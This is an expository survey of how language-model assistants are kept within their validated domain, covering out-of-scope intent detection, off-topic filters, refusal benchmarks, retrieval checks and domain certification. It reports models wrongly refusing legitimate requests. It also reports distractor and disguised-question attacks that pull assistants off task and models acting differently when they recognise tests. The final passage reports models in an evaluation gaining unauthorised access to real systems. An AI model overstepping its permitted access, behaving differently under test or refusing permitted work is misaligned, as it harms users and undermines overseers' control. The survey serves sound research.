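Test data for assistants is better because researchers can define the operating domain precisely. These assistants assign each request to an intent, one of a fixed set of actions such as transferring money or setting a reminder. A request that matches no intent is out of scope.

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, which became the standard collection. It has 150 intents in ten areas, including banking, travel and cooking, with 150 requests for each intent. Another 1,200 requests are out of scope, 1,000 of them for testing. Paid contributors wrote both kinds the same way, so a detector can't rely on differences in style. The out-of-scope requests were hard to collect, because only about 69% of those written to be out of scope matched none of the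 intents.

Classifiers of the time sorted in-scope requests well but often missed out-of-scope ones. BERT, the most accurate, classified about 97% of in-scope requests correctly. When out-of-scope requests were added to its training as a 151st class, it caught 40% of them with 100 training examples and 59% with 250. The highest rate for any system was 66%, but that system was less accurate on in-scope requests. Larson and colleagues also trained a separate BERT detector after adding 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the 250 out-of-scope examples. It caught only 40%, presumably because encyclopedia sentences are very different from what people say to an assistant.

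The most informative recent comparison is *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026). Rodrigues and Vas gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, the list of intents but no training examples, and let it answer that none applied. They compared it with RoBERTa, fine-tuned on 15,250 labelled requests including 250 out-of-scope ones, and with a simple classifier based on word counts. The share of in-scope requests that each system wrongly rejected can be calculated from the paper's other figures.

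| System | In-scope requests classified correctly | Out-of-scope requests caught | In-scope requests wrongly rejected | Median time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 90.7% | 36.4% | about 1.0% | under 0.1 ms |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 96.0% | 58.1% | about 0.2% | 2.4 ms |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.2% | 85.6% | about 3.5% | 981 ms |

Claude caught far more out-of-scope requests than RoBERTa, but it also rejected about 14 times as many legitimate ones. Rodrigues and Vas compared the systems at one setting each. RoBERTa would also catch more if it rejected every low-confidence request, so Claude may have caught more partly because it rejects requests more readily.

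Out-of-scope requests make up 18% of the test set but may be rarer in service, which would change the trade-off. Suppose they make up 1% of 10,000 requests. Claude would catch 86 of the 100 out-of-scope requests and reject about 350 legitimate ones, so only about one in five of its rejections would be correct. RoBERTa would catch 58 and reject about 24 legitimate ones, so about 70% of its rejections would be correct. Claude's setting may still be preferable if a needless rejection only means asking the customer to rephrase, but it may not be if a member of staff has to handle each rejection.

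The results also warrant caution because the team tested only one language model and one of the researchers works for a company that makes voice assistants. Claude's training text may also include some of CLINC150's requests, because the dataset has been public since 2019.

Asking a language model also lets engineers change the operating domain by editing a list of intents. Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents into two imaginary apps with 75 each. RoBERTa, trained for the first app, classified 96.8% of that app's requests correctly and none of the other's, because it had no labels for them. Claude classified about 94% of each app's requests correctly when given that app's list.

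They also tested tolerance to transcription errors by turning 120 requests into speech, adding noise, and transcribing the result with speech-recognition software. At the highest noise level, where about 29% of the words were wrong, Claude's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 92.5%, while the word-count classifier's fell from 92.5% to 80%. A perplexity monitor would probably flag many of those transcripts, even though Claude still handled most of them correctly.

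A designer can combine a fast classifier with a slower language model. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) describes a system in which the classifier handles requests on which it is confident. The system sends the rest to a language model with a short list of the most likely intents, and the model picks one or answers that the request is out of scope. Training requires no real out-of-scope requests. For each in-scope request, the program builds an extra example that leaves the correct intent off the list, so the right answer is "out of scope". Sending only uncertain requests to the language model saves time, but an out-of-scope request that the classifier labels confidently never reaches the language model.

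### Confident mistakes on new kinds of text

Learned components often make confident mistakes on unfamiliar text. The clearest evidence comes from programs that try to tell human writing from machine writing. These programs are not domain monitors, but they show how a learned component's confidence behaves when the topic changes.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained RoBERTa to detect machine-written text using nine kinds of text, such as business reviews, news and stories, and tested it on a tenth. They did this ten times, holding out a different kind each time, with 10,000 texts in total, half of them written by people. The classifier gave 99.4% of the texts a probability of being machine-written that was either at most 5% or at least 95%, but only 69% of these confident answers were correct. A monitor that accepted all of them would have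 flagged only 0.6% of the texts and missed every error in the other 99.4%.

The classifier labelled 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts (60.4%) as machine-written with near certainty. These false positives made up at least 95% of its confident errors. Anyone using the tool to check students' essays in a new subject could have accused most of the honest students.

The average AUROC over the ten held-out kinds was 0.934, but AUROC measures only the order of the scores. If the human texts in a new domain score 0.97 and the machine texts 0.999, the order is perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 labels them all machine-written. To choose a better threshold, engineers need texts from the new domain that they know people wrote. Even with the threshold set to give a 1% false alarm rate on each held-out kind, the classifier caught an average of 58.8% of the machine texts. Shen and colleagues adapted the classifier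 using ten labelled examples of each class from the new domain and combined the adapted version with the original, which raised the average to 69.0%.

Language also changes when the topic stays the same. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) reports that Pangram, a commercial detector, was nearly perfect on older language models but recognised only 34% of texts from GPT 5.4 just after that model's release. Human writing changes too, which can mislead a method fitted to older text. One method for estimating the share of machine-written sentences, fitted to scientific abstracts from 2010, gave 15.1% for abstracts from 2020, when the true share was presumably close to zero. A threshold calibrated on one year's messages can therefore become wrong even if the assistant and its list of tasks stay the same. Engineers have to recalibrate it on recent text and, if they need labels,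 check that the labels are still reliable.

### Why unrelated datasets make easy tests

Many published scores come from treating one dataset as familiar and an unrelated one as unfamiliar. Two such datasets usually differ in length, punctuation, vocabulary and topic, and a detector can separate them using any one of these differences. When Arora and colleagues trained a simple word-count classifier to tell the two collections of film reviews apart, its AUROC was 1.000. A perplexity detector that reaches 0.979 on the same pair has therefore solved an easy problem, and its score doesn't show how well it would detect unfamiliar requests written in the same style as familiar ones.

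The same word-count classifier reached only 0.775 on the reviews edited to reverse the verdict, even though its training data included examples of them. These reviews are nearly identical to familiar ones except for the words that reverse the verdict. Out-of-domain messages to a deployed system may often be similarly close to familiar ones, because most people who write to a bank's assistant want something to do with banking.

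Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, built two datasets with unfamiliar requests that belong to the assistant's general subject but match none of its intents. Pretrained networks did poorly on these requests, particularly when the intents were finely divided and there were few training examples. The researchers identify keywords shared with supported intents as one thing to examine. CLINC150 contains some requests like this but also many on quite different subjects, so a high average score on it can hide poor performance on the closely related ones.

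A team can search its own records for unsupported inputs that closely resemble supported ones, such as requests that staff had to handle because the assistant couldn't. It can also change as few words as possible in a supported request so that the correct action is different. *AP-OOD* notes that results on particular datasets may poorly predict general performance, since most plausible unfamiliar inputs remain untested.

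### An easy request and a hard one

The CLINC150 dataset includes the in-scope request "move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking" and the out-of-scope request "how are my sports teams doing". For an assistant that can move money between a customer's own accounts but cannot pay anyone else, "move 100 dollars from my savings to my landlord", an example invented here, is also out of scope. It is harder to detect because it differs from the supported request by only one word.

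The scores below are also invented, with each word counted as one token.

| Request | Perplexity (alarm above 8) | Embedding distance from the supported request (alarm above 3) | Classifier's confidence (alarm below 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| … to my checking | 2.0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| How are my sports teams doing | 20 | 7.0 | 0.35 |
| … to my landlord | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.97 |

All three scores flag the question about sports and accept the payment to the landlord. Suppose the tuned language model gives each word of the supported request a probability of 0.5, so its perplexity is 2. If "landlord" has a probability of 0.01 and the other eight words stay at 0.5, the perplexity rises only to 3.1 because it averages over all nine words. Embedding distance also uses an average. If the embeddings of "checking" and "landlord" are 9 units apart and the other embeddings stay the same, the average moves by 1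 unit. The classifier is confident because "move", "dollars" and "from my savings" all indicate a transfer.

Lowering the perplexity threshold to 3 would catch the landlord, but it would also flag legitimate transfers that contain one unusual word, such as a customer's nickname for an account. A monitor based on the single most surprising word would flag those transfers too.

Asking a language model could work, depending on how the list it is given is worded. If the entry is only "transfer", the model could reasonably accept the request. The wording "transfer between the customer's own accounts" gives it the information it needs, though it may still get some cases wrong.

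The most dependable check comes after the classifier. To make a transfer, the assistant has to match the destination to an account, and a rule can stop the transaction if "landlord" is not among the customer's own accounts. The rule checks the destination against a fixed list, much as a drone's altimeter reading can be checked against a permitted range. This works because the request leads to an action with a few named parts. If the customer had asked whether to pay the landlord early, the assistant would have answered in free text, and there would be no account number to check.

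## Keeping a specialised language model in its declared domain

An assistant that answers engineers' questions from an aircraft maintenance manual also replies in free text, but its designers can still check the request, the manual passages it finds, and the answer.

They first have to write down the validated domain, which is the set of uses and inputs for which they have test evidence that the model performs acceptably. For a hypothetical maintenance assistant, it might look like this.

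| Aspect | Validated domain | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Finding and explaining a procedure, a limit or a part number; no fault diagnosis, no approval of departures from the manual | Requires some understanding of the request |
| Sources | Current revision of the manual, for aircraft variants A and B | Look up the aircraft's registration in a list |
| Languages | English | Language-identification software |
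| Users | Licensed engineers at one company | Login |
| Conversation length | Up to six questions | Counter |

Each limit should match what was tested. If no tested conversation had more than six questions, a seventh question is outside the domain, however ordinary it looks. Simple rules can enforce every row except the one on tasks, which most of the research concerns.

### Off-topic filters

An off-topic filter is a classifier that checks each request before the assistant answers it. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes one built for a JPMorgan chatbot that answers questions about a cash-management product. The team took 250 ordinary requests from the bank's logs and used a language model to generate 250 off-topic ones. To make the artificial requests more realistic, they had a second model classify requests as real or artificial and explain its answers, then used the explanations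 to revise the first model's instructions. They then trained a small language model, with a billion parameters, on all 500 requests.

The test used 200 real requests that people had labelled, 46 of them off topic. The filter classified 76% correctly, slightly below the 77% it would have reached by accepting every request. Its macro F1 score was 0.66. An F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and the macro version averages it over the two classes. The accuracy and F1 score together imply that the filter caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic requests and wrongly rejected about 24 of the 154 legitimate ones.

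GPT-5.2, given the same job through a written prompt, did worse. Going by its figures, it caught only about two of the 46. Another language model wrote the prompt, so the result may reflect the prompt as much as GPT-5.2.

Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, describe a method from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, for building a filter for off-topic requests before an assistant has any users. The developers first describe what counts as off topic and list awkward cases, such as very short requests. GPT-4o then writes many pairs of a system prompt (the developer's instructions, which define the assistant's task) and a user's request, with a label for whether the request fits. The developers train a small classifier on these pairs. The classifier takes the system prompt as an input, so a company can in principle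 use the same filter for a new assistant by supplying its system prompt.

The table gives results on 17,201 artificial pairs kept out of training.

| Method | Off-topic requests caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that processes both texts together | 99% | 99% |
| Classifier that encodes each text separately | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4o, instructed to refuse off-topic requests | 97% | 94% |
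| Nearest of six stored examples | 63% | 94% |
| Similarity between request and system prompt | 42% | 97% |

Chua and colleagues also paired harmful requests from three other collections with randomly chosen system prompts. The classifier that processes the prompt and request together caught between 74% and 83% of these requests, depending on the collection, while the one that encodes them separately caught between 86% and 99%. The first classifier had done better on the artificial data, so a team that chose its filter from the table alone would have picked the weaker one for these requests.

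The test requests probably contribute a lot to the gap between 99% at GovTech and about 48% at JPMorgan, though the filters and their training also differed. The artificial off-topic requests include plain mismatches, such as asking for a Python program, which are easier to detect than the near misses a bank's chatbot probably receives. Chua and colleagues warn that artificial requests may differ from real ones. They worked mostly in English and leave conversations of several turns to future work.

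Filters also reject valid requests. *Carolina Guide* (2026), which describes an assistant for questions about university policy, reports that strict filters often refuse valid questions containing a term associated with a forbidden subject. A maintenance filter trained to refuse questions about the weather might likewise refuse one about the weather radar. When the university's system rejects a question, it searches its documents for related material and offers reworded questions that the user can click on. False alarms then inconvenience users less, so designers can set a stricter threshold.

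### Refusal by the assistant itself

The designers could instruct the assistant to refuse anything off topic instead of adding a separate filter. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote system prompts for 21 specialised assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, and gave the prompts to a range of language models. Each assistant received in-scope questions, 3,351 off-topic exam questions on subjects such as law and anatomy, and the same exam questions disguised in wording that suited its job.

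| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The larger commercial models of 2025 did well on plain off-topic questions, and later models may do better. But models differ enough that a company can't assume its own will refuse reliably. Exam questions are also easy to recognise as off topic, and the in-scope questions were clean ones that GPT-5 wrote and three people approved.

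Small changes to the instructions had large effects. Lengthening Llama's system prompt from one paragraph to six raised its refusals of plain off-topic questions from 18% to 85%, but with eight paragraphs they fell to 71%. Following each request with a reminder to concentrate on the system prompt raised Llama's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85%. The same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reject 43% of legitimate questions, up from 3%. Results also varied by language, with one Mistral model accepting 73% of in-scope questions in English but only 49% in Hindi. A change of model, prompt or language therefore calls for a new test.

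A team can also train the model to stay on topic. In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) created 1,080 artificial conversations in nine areas, including health, taxes and insurance. Each follows detailed instructions about what the assistant may discuss. A language model then wrote five distractors for each conversation. These are user messages meant to draw the assistant off its task, and the correct reply to every one was a standard refusal. The researchers kept banking out of the training data and tested the model on it.

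A model with 43 billion parameters, trained on these conversations, refused 99% of the artificial distractors. Two experts wrote 100 more distractors for 20 of the banking conversations. The same model refused 75% of them, and GPT-4-Turbo, without the training, refused 53%. A version trained on conversations from a different language model refused 95%, but it also refused 3.3% of legitimate messages, compared with 0.5% for the first model.

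The artificial distractors were easier because two thirds of them left the permitted subject altogether. Only about a third of the experts' distractors did so, and the rest broke other instructions, such as what order the conversation should follow. The paper gives the example of an assistant that has just booked a flight to Miami. A request for a good novel is off topic, but a question about the best beaches near Miami follows from the booking and is harder to refuse. A maintenance assistant would face the same difficulty if an engineer asked where to buy a replacement part cheaply.

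The models engaged with distractors more often later in a conversation. When Sreedhar and colleagues inserted distractors at different points in 20 conversations, GPT-4-Turbo engaged with 14% of those at the first turn and 19% of those at the ninth. Before the training, the 43-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 22% to 86% over the same turns. After the training, it rose from 0% to 2%.

Answering one off-topic question can also make a model more likely to answer others. Lei and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 as an assistant for personnel questions. It normally refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53% of those that followed a disguised one it had answered. Like the frames of a landing, the messages in a conversation are therefore not independent, so a test made up of separate single questions will overstate how reliably the assistant refuses off-topic questions.

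### Distance from the validated questions

The designers could instead measure how far the embedding of each new request is from those of the questions used in validation.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) compares requests with the documents instead. Its method computes an embedding for every document and finds the directions in which these embeddings vary most. It then keeps the directions that best separate questions the documents can answer from those they can't, and classifies a new question by its position along them. Each collection of documents needs its own calculation, so a maintenance assistant with a new manual would need a new detector.

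The meaning of a large distance depends on what has changed. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a calibrated check on a language model's internal features and tests it separately on two kinds of change: requests the service doesn't support, and supported requests that are worded differently. A maintenance assistant should refuse the first kind and answer the second, such as a supported question that an engineer writes in abbreviations. On ordinary traffic, used as a control, the scores stayed near chance, as they should when nothing has changed.

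A distance check can fail simply because new inputs are much longer than the stored examples. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines a filter that compares a language model's internal features for a new input with those for stored examples. When the stored examples had at most 256 tokens and the new inputs had more than 1,000, the AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.60, little better than chance. The filter was designed to detect risky inputs in general, not off-topic ones, but the maintenance assistant could have the same problem if its designers stored single questions and then scored whole conversations.

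Shaheen and Mendelson add that false rejections may be more common for some topics or groups of users than for others. An engineer who works on a rarely serviced system, or who writes English as a second language, might be refused far more often than average. The remedy is to measure the false alarm rate separately for each group, as for parallel runways and dusk.

### When retrieval finds nothing

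The maintenance assistant would probably use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches the manual for relevant passages and gives them to the language model along with the question. If the search finds nothing relevant, the question may be off topic or the manual may not cover it. The assistant should decline to answer in both cases, so the search it already needs can also serve as a domain check.

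The closest industrial parallel is an assistant for railway engineers, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026). It computes the similarity between the question and each retrieved passage, and rejects the question if the average is below 0.3. After the model writes an answer, a second check applies a threshold of 0.5.

Averaging the similarities can make the system reject a question that the manual answers. Suppose the search returns five passages, of which one answers the question exactly, with a similarity of 0.9, and four are irrelevant, with 0.1 each. The average is 0.26, so the system rejects the question. Using the highest similarity avoids this error, but then a single misleading passage is enough to let a question through.

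A language model can judge relevance instead. The chatbot in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) retrieves up to ten document or section titles and uses the model to check whether the question matches any of them. If none match, it replies that the question is outside its area and suggests rewording it. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes two checks in a service for scientists who submit protein structures to a public database. A quick call to a language model filters out messages such as sales pitches and job applications before the search. The main model then has instructions to report when the retrieved passages are insufficient.

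An assistant can find a relevant passage and still give an answer that the passage does not support. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* also tested whether sentence embeddings could identify such answers. The AUROC was close to chance, between about 0.46 and 0.56, because a contradiction can depend on a detail that barely changes the embedding. For example, if the manual gives a torque of 25 newton metres and the assistant writes 52, the two sentences are almost identical. Rejecting any answer that contains a number absent from the cited passage would catch this error, but would miss a number copied from the wrong line.

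### Domain certification

The error rates so far come from tests on particular requests and could differ for another set. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical upper bound on the probability that the system gives a particular out-of-domain answer. The bound holds for every possible request.

Let x be the request and y a complete answer of N tokens. L(y|x) is the probability that the main language model generates y in response to x.

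1. Train a small guide model on in-domain text only. It assigns a probability G(y) to an answer without receiving the request.
2. Let the main model write an answer y.
3. Accept y if log₂ [L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ kN, where k is a threshold that the designer chooses.
4. Otherwise, let the main model try again, up to T times in all. If the rule rejects every attempt, decline to answer.

Like the likelihood ratio for detecting unfamiliar requests, the rule compares two models' probabilities, but for the answer rather than the request. It rejects an answer to which the main model assigns a much higher probability than the guide does. Multiplying k by N adjusts for the length of the answer.

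The bound follows in a few lines. On any one attempt, the system gives the answer y only if the main model writes it and the rule accepts it. If the rule would reject y, the probability is zero. If the rule would accept y, then L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). The probability is therefore at most 2^(kN) × G(y) in both cases, and allowing T attempts multiplies it by at most T:

P(system answers y | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

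The request x does not appear on the right-hand side because the guide never receives it, so no wording of the request can raise the limit.

Suppose the main model assigns a probability of 0.4 to each token of a ten-token answer. The guide assigns 0.05 to each token if the answer is about maintenance and 0.001 if it is a recipe. The log ratio per token is 3.0 for the maintenance answer and 8.6 for the recipe, so k = 4 accepts the first and rejects the second. With one attempt, the bound for the recipe is 2⁴⁰ × 0.001¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸. The bound has no practical effect on the maintenance answer, because it is about 0.11 and the main model gives that answer a probability of only 0.0001.

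Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, among other subjects. The main model had 8 billion parameters and the guide had 184 million. The researchers trained the guide on about 200,000 medical questions and answers, then on some of the main model's own answers. The out-of-domain examples were general-knowledge questions and answers on other topics.

A threshold chosen only for detection rejected 99% of the out-of-domain answers and 1% of the medical ones. Keeping the bound below 10⁻⁵ for every out-of-domain answer in the test set meant rejecting more medical answers, including 15% of the good ones when the system allowed one attempt. On a medical benchmark, the main model alone scored 73.4%. Counting only correct answers that the rule also accepted, the score was 66.7% with a bound of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, so the rule discarded about 9% and 35% of the correct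 answers, respectively. Allowing more attempts lets more good answers through, and the bound grows only in proportion to the number of attempts.

### What the certificate leaves out

The bound applies to one answer at a time. A million forbidden answers, each with a probability of at most 10⁻⁵, could have a total probability of 1, so the certificate doesn't rule out that the system always gives one of them. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the bounds over all forbidden answers is infeasible, and they certify the worst case in a finite test set instead. They suggest a bound of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one out-of-domain answer a year. That reasoning works for a single forbidden answer, but for a large set the bound on each would have to be much lower, and the system would lose correspondingly more good answers.

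The guide doesn't see the request, which protects it from manipulation but also means that the rule can't detect whether an answer fits the question. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower. The guide gives this answer a high probability because it would be fine for a question about tax returns. They suggest training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, so that the subject would affect the probability the guide assigns.

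The largest gap is answers that are on topic but wrong. Emde and colleagues concede that a small guide often can't distinguish a sentence from its opposite. "Close the fuel valve before removing the pump" and "Open the fuel valve before removing the pump" differ by one word, and both are typical of a maintenance manual. The certificate would allow either, although for this assistant the wrong instruction is far more dangerous than an off-topic recipe.

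The system also has to run the guide on every answer, and the designers need the main model's token probabilities, which a supplier may not provide.

### Four requests to the maintenance assistant

The table shows how the checks would probably respond to four invented requests. The filter and the distance check examine only the latest message.

| Request | Off-topic filter | Distance from validated questions | Retrieval | Certification rule | Rules on variant and length |
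|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the torque for the main wheel bolts? (variant A) | Accepts | Accepts | Finds the right passage | Accepts | Accept |
| The same question, for variant C | Accepts | Accepts | Finds the passage for A or B | Accepts | Variant rule rejects |
| Write a covering letter for my job application | Rejects | Rejects | Finds nothing relevant | Rejects the letter | Accept |
| And on the other side? (tenth question, variant A) | May reject | May reject | May find nothing | Accepts | Length rule rejects |

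The system should accept the request about variant A. The remaining risk is that the answer contains an error, and of the checks discussed here, only comparing its numbers with the cited passage addresses that risk.

Variant C is the most dangerous case because everything about the request looks familiar. The correct answer is the same as for A if C has the same wheels, but if the wheels differ, the same question has a different correct answer, which Tamang and colleagues would class as semantic shift. An engineer might not mention the variant, so the system should ask for the aircraft's registration before answering and look it up in the list of validated aircraft. This works as long as the engineer enters the right registration and somebody keeps the list up to date.

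The covering letter is the only request that every content check would catch, and it resembles the off-topic requests in most published tests.

A follow-up such as "And on the other side?" is on topic, but only someone who has read the conversation can tell. A filter that examines only the latest message may reject it as too vague, however early in the conversation it comes. The designers could have a language model rewrite each follow-up as a complete question, or give the filter the whole conversation, which brings back the problem with long inputs. Neither change would detect that the conversation has become too long. A counter detects this with certainty, and the assistant can then start a new conversation and ask for the aircraft's registration again. Starting again also removes earlier messages about another aircraft, which the model might have confused with the current one.

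### The claim in the safety case

An off-topic filter supports a limited claim, for example that it lets through at most 5% of off-topic requests of the kinds tested and rejects at most 2% of validated requests. Even this claim needs a fair amount of evidence. JPMorgan's test contained 46 off-topic requests, and catching 22 of them is compatible with a true detection rate between about 34% and 62%. Such rates hold only if requests in service come from the same distribution as the test requests, and anyone who deliberately rewords requests to get past the filter violates that condition.

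In the safety case, the claim about the filter supports the claim that the assistant's test results apply to the requests the filter accepts. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 950 are in the validated domain, 30 concern variant C and 20 are off topic. The assistant answers 3% of validated questions wrongly, which gives about 28 wrong answers. The filter catches 19 of the 20 off-topic requests and none of those about variant C. With no evidence about variant C, a cautious analyst counts all 30 of those answers as wrong, along with the answer to the one off-topic request that got through. Up to about 6% of the 981 answers could then be wrong, twice the tested rate.

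Adding the rule on variants reduces the errors to about 3% of 951 answers. An off-topic filter with no misses would have removed only one more error. Nearly all the remaining errors are wrong answers to validated questions, and the designers can reduce those only by improving the assistant or checking its answers against the manual.

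## Whether a general-purpose language model has a domain to monitor

The designers of the maintenance assistant could write its validated domain in a short table. Developers offer general-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, for almost any task people can put into words. A rule therefore has no boundary to check inputs against, as with the car meant to drive anywhere.

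A monitor could still compare requests with some body of data, but somebody has to decide which data count as in-distribution. The candidates are the model's pretraining text, the examples later used to train it as an assistant, and the evaluations that support the claim that it is safe.

### The pretraining corpus

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. Few developers of leading models publish this collection, so outsiders can't check whether it contains a given kind of request. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe the same obstacle for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They add that the boundary of the distribution is "ill-defined" for such models, because there is no fixed list of the concepts these models learn. Shaheen and Mendelson likewise call the boundary blurry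 for language models.

Even a developer who has the training data would learn little from comparing requests with it. The data is so broad that alarms would be rare, and the model can still answer an in-distribution request wrongly, for example by repeating a medical myth that appears on thousands of web pages in that data.

Lin and colleagues respond by redefining an OOD object as one that models have learned weakly, either because it has little to do with the picture's main scene or because it appears in an unusual form. Several image-text models scored pairs of images and objects. Pairs that all the models flagged became the hard questions (about 18,000), and pairs that only some flagged became the simple ones (about 22,000). People checked the results. Ten current models did notably worse on these questions, although the objects were of common kinds. Some of that drop comes from the selection,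 which favoured objects that similar models find hard. The test is useful, but it measures what models have learned badly rather than what their training data lacked.

### The post-training data

Post-training is further training on example conversations, human preferences and tasks with checkable answers. It uses much less data than pretraining, and that data is much closer to what users ask.

Gaps in training datasets can affect a model's performance. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models decline to answer questions that have no definite answer. The Tülu 3 models have public checkpoints from each stage of post-training. The stage that uses example conversations made the 8-billion-parameter version much worse at declining when a question lacked essential details. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the open post-training datasets may contain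 too few such questions.

But plentiful post-training data did not guarantee good performance either. Models given extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined unanswerable questions less often than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science, the main focus of that training. A monitor that used the post-training data as its reference would have treated those questions as familiar.

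Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about such a reference set. In *Trust The Typical*, they argue that acceptable requests, however varied, occupy a fairly concentrated region of embedding space, so a monitor can learn that region and flag anything outside it. Their reference set has about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public collections of instructions for assistants. For each new prompt, the method computes three embeddings and checks, among other things, whether the new prompt is as close to a reference prompt as the reference prompt's own near neighbours are. A statistical model fitted to the reference prompts turns these measurements into a score.

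With the threshold set to catch 95% of the offensive posts in one collection, the method flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts, while the best competing system flagged 75.2%. It reached an AUROC of 0.996 on policy violations involving code, and its results varied by less than 2% across more than 14 languages. Some of these tests may be easy because the harmful and harmless examples came from different datasets and may differ in style. The method also reduced needless refusals by 75% on a benchmark designed to measure them, and style alone is less likely to explain that result.

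These are good results for detecting harmful prompts, but they don't show that the model answers typical prompts correctly. The model can still answer an ordinary question about a tax rule incorrectly.

### The evaluation set

The evaluation set contains the tasks on which somebody ran the model and judged what it did. Only this set supplies evidence of acceptable performance, so only this set fits the word "validated". However, it also includes tasks the model failed, and a request that resembles those tasks is outside the validated domain even though it resembles part of the evaluation set.

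*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, says that evaluations before release "generally have insufficient coverage". Testers choose many of the prompts because they are difficult or likely to provoke a failure, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, measured coverage with sparse autoencoders, treating each feature as a concept. The coverage of concept c in benchmark b is

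χ(b, c) = total activation of c in b / average total activation of all concepts in b,

with activations averaged over the tokens of each question so that long questions don't dominate. A value of 1 means that the concept gets average attention.

One study used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to measure how well ten common benchmarks cover a list of more than 45,000 concepts. Most concepts had low coverage, but a few, including English football, had high coverage. Concepts related to an assistant's own instructions or to staying professional during role-play were among the least covered. The benchmarks completely missed 314 concepts (about 1%), including some legal ones.

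The 1% figure overstates the coverage. An arithmetic problem about a tenant's rent may activate a concept related to tenancy without testing whether the model gives sound legal advice. The method also can't reveal gaps in concepts that the autoencoder never learned. On the other hand, a developer's full set of release tests may cover more than the ten public benchmarks do.

Average scores also hide differences within the tested area. Bohacek and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model scored 54% overall on a mathematics benchmark but between 27% and 74% on individual topics.

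### Familiar requests with wrong answers

A monitor that compared each request perfectly with the evaluation set would still miss errors caused by a task's difficulty. *FailureScope* (2026) pools 2,664 tasks from six well-known public benchmarks of school mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. The models used to sort the tasks all failed 836 of them (31%) and disagreed on another 417. The pool is only part of those benchmarks, so 31% is not the models' normal error rate on them, and newer models may pass more of the tasks. But the failed tasks are not novel, since they come from some of the most widely used tests in the field. If the evaluation set included them, the monitor would find an exact match for each one.

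Li and colleagues object that detectors don't really measure novelty, but for a general-purpose language model, even a detector that measured it perfectly would fail, because equally familiar requests can differ greatly in difficulty. "Find the prime factors of this number" is an easy request if the number is 91 and a hopeless one if it is the product of two 200-digit primes. Lin and colleagues similarly caution that although unfamiliar data can cause hallucinations, in which a model invents facts, many hallucinations have other causes.

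Users also combine familiar parts into tasks that nobody has tested. A model may have passed tests in contract law, in Portuguese and in writing spreadsheet formulas, but never been tested on a request that needs all three. Each part looks normal on its own, as each feature value did to the box monitor. Testing every combination is impractical. With 100 subjects, 50 kinds of task and 20 languages, there are 100,000 combinations. Claiming an error rate below 1% takes 300 error-free answers for each, so the developer would have to grade 30 million answers. In practice, developers assume that performance on one combination carries over to similar ones. That may often be true, but the developer has to justify it in the safety case with evidence other than a similarity score.

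### What the prompt leaves out

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to act over many steps. The effects of its actions depend on accounts, permissions and network connections, which its prompt may omit or describe wrongly.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes such a case. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations in all. The models' task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left a connection open. The models mostly treated the real systems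 they reached as part of the exercise.

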